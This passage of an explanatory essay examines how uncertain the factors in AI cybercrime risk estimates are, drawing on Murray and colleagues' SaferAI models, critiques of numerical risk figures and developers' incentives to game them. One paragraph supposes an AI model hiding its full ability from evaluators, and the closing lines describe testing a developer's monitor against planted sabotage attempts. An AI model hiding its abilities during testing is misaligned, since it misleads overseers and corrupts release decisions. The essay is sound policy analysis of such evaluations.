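This amounts to 1,000 attempts and 20 successful attacks. Nobody knows any of the four factors exactly. If each has a 90 percent chance of being between one third and three times its stated value, the number of attackers is probably between about 67 and 600.

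If all four factors were three times too low, the true damage would be 81 times higher. But independent errors are unlikely to be that large and all point the same way. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the combined error of n equal, independent terms is √n times the error of one. The product of n such factors is therefore uncertain by about

3^√n

With four uncertain factors, the total is uncertain by 3², or 9 times, in either direction. If a perfect trial confirmed that the chance of success was 2 percent, the other three factors would still leave the total uncertain by 3^1.73, or about 6.7 times.

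| Factors measured exactly | Uncertainty of the total, either way | Likely range of yearly damage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 times | $2.2 million to $180 million |
| One | 6.7 times | $3 million to $134 million |
| Two | 4.7 times | $4.2 million to $95 million |
| Three | 3 times | $6.7 million to $60 million |

A regulator who wanted the top of the range to stay below $100 million would need a measurement of a second factor, such as the number of attackers, even if the first had been measured perfectly. Testing the AI model cannot reveal the number of attackers, which depends on how many criminals there are, what they could earn elsewhere and how likely the police are to catch them.

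Tests of real models would narrow the uncertainty less than this perfect trial, because a test score is not a success rate against real victims. If the score narrowed the uncertainty about success from a factor of three to a factor of two, the total would still be uncertain by a factor of about 7.6. Some steps of an attack have no suitable test. Murray and colleagues found none for deceiving people, so they had to assume that scores on hacking tasks were also some guide to a model's ability to deceive.

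Their results resemble the invented example. In their nine models, holding any one factor fixed was never enough to explain the spread in total damage. Their human experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chances of success. The quantities are hard to estimate because criminal groups don't publish their costs or failed attempts, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Different sources give very different values for the same statistic.

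The errors may also not be independent. More people would probably attempt an attack that works more often, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out this connection. If the errors in the two factors were perfectly correlated, the total in the example would be uncertain by a factor of about 15 instead of 9. But measuring the success rate would then also reveal the number of attackers, and would cut the uncertainty to a factor of 4.7. Model tests are therefore more useful when criminals' behaviour follows the model's abilities more closely.

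A poor test can add more error to the estimate than a good one can remove. SaferAI's experts base their estimates of all four factors on what the AI model can do. If the evaluators don't find its full ability, or the model hides it, every factor may come out too low. Suppose each should be twice as high. The true damage would then be $320 million, which is 16 (2⁴) times the estimate and well outside the range in the table. Murray and colleagues expect that if analysts included this possibility in their risk models, it would outweigh every other source of uncertainty. A regulator should therefore spend heavily on testing AI models properly, even though the best test would leave the total damage very uncertain.

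### Should regulators demand numbers?

Some researchers think such estimates do more harm than good. In 2024 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a probability can make speculation look like evidence. They were writing about existential catastrophe, which has no past cases, whereas cybercrime has at least patchy statistics. But readers may well mistake "$20 million" in a company's report for something like an audited figure. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that risk scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, especially when officials use them to compare different kinds of risk or decide where to spend money.

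The usual reply is to report a range. Wisakanto and colleagues, for example, recommend that assessors use broad bands and write down the evidence and assumptions behind each one. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, concede that estimates for rare catastrophes may yield a very broad range instead of a clear line. They still recommend estimating likelihood and impact, with a safety margin and qualitative assessments, and argue for thresholds that are "good, not perfect".

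Giving a range resolves the problem of false precision only if the regulator decides in advance how to use it. Otherwise, a company with a range of $2.2 million to $180 million could cite the low end to the regulator and the high end if something went wrong. If the regulator compares the high end with its limit, the company benefits from reducing its uncertainty, but also from understating it. Murray and colleagues' ranges probably understate the total damage where rare attacks cause most of it, because they cover uncertainty about the average and not the full spread of outcomes.

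*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) introduces an alternative to probabilities that uses two numbers, belief and plausibility. Belief is the weight of evidence that supports a claim, and plausibility is all the weight that doesn't count against it. Lohn sees little empirical evidence about catastrophic AI risk and points out that analysts don't have to ask experts for a single best guess.

Suppose a panel is weighing evidence on whether damage will exceed $100 million. It assigns 10 percent to yes and 30 percent to no, and leaves 60 percent uncommitted because that evidence could fit either answer. Belief is then 10 percent and plausibility 70 percent. If the panel had to state one probability, it might say 40 percent. A panel with excellent data might say the same, but the 60-point gap between belief and plausibility shows that this panel knows very little. CSET, which published the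 brief, says policymakers need to ask only two simple questions to use the method. The method lets a panel report its ignorance more honestly, but an outsider would find the 10 and 70 no easier to verify than the 40.

A deeper objection is that nobody can list everything that might go wrong. *Dark Speculation* (2025) distinguishes between events that analysts can list but can't assign probabilities to, and "radical uncertainty", where they can't think of all the relevant events. Regulators of advanced AI face radical uncertainty, and a range of estimates for the listed events doesn't cover the missing ones. Even lists of familiar crimes quickly become selective. SaferAI's categories allow about 560 combinations of attacker, target and type of attack, and it modelled nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues admit that their selection favours attacks that were common in the past, but think this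 may be reasonable for forecasts of about a year.

This is a good argument against treating the summed risk of nine scenarios as the total risk from an AI model. It is less persuasive against estimating the risk of each scenario, because a developer that has to name the attacks it considered also shows outsiders which ones it left out.

Critics can also point to how much experts disagree. Murray and colleagues checked whether each of their nine human experts gave wider ranges on questions where that expert's answer was further from the group's average. The correlation averaged 0.38, but it was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another. Some experts hardly lowered their confidence when their answers were far from everyone else's. One gave an estimate for attackers with AI that was a third of the baseline for attackers without it, apparently because the expert had ignored the baseline.

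Murray and colleagues see the disagreement as a reason to publish numbers. Two experts who both call a risk "moderate" may not discover that one expects ten times as many attackers as the other, and a regulator would not know which evidence to collect. Numbers also give reviewers something specific to dispute. In a small experiment, the researchers secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. The experiment had only one reviewer, and he could have missed errors that everyone in the field shares, but it would be hard to run the same test on a report that used only words such as "unlikely".

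People can also learn from a numerical estimate that turns out to be wrong. If a model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold and crime statistics show no change, its builders have to find out why. One of SaferAI's risk models predicts that once AI can solve every task in one of the hacking tests, ransomware gangs will carry out many more "double extortion" attacks, in which they lock and steal a victim's data. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice.

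The evidence will be hard to interpret because AI models and criminal habits change at the same time. The gang Cl0p, once known for double extortion, now increasingly steals data without encrypting it. If other gangs did the same, the count could fall even while AI made them more effective. Murray and colleagues consider predictions about controlled trials, registered before the trials begin, a cleaner test.

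Developers will also have a reason to game numbers that determine whether they may release a model. German banks' estimates of borrower default were too low only where a low figure reduced the capital they had to hold. In the AI example, a developer could lower each factor by 30 percent, to 140 attackers, 3.5 attempts, 1.4 percent success and $700,000 of damage. Every value would still be well within the plausible range, but the total would fall by 76 percent, to $4.8 million.

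A verbal rating is no safer, since a developer could describe either total as "low" and nobody could tell that it had changed its assumptions. Regulators could make gaming harder by setting some of the factors themselves. The number of criminal groups and their usual takings without AI don't depend on which company is reporting, so every developer could start from the same official values and justify only the changes it expects from its own model. If the developer in the example could lower only the success rate, by 30 percent, the total would fall by 30 percent instead of 76. The official values might be wrong, but the error would affect every developer alike, and researchers could challenge the values in public.

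Regulators can also act without a reliable estimate. Tokson (2024) argues in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that policymakers should address AI risks now, even though they are uncertain and hard to quantify. A developer may not know whether the chance of serious sabotage is one in 1,000 or one in 100,000, but it can still let an evaluator plant 300 sabotage attempts and count how many the developer's monitor misses.
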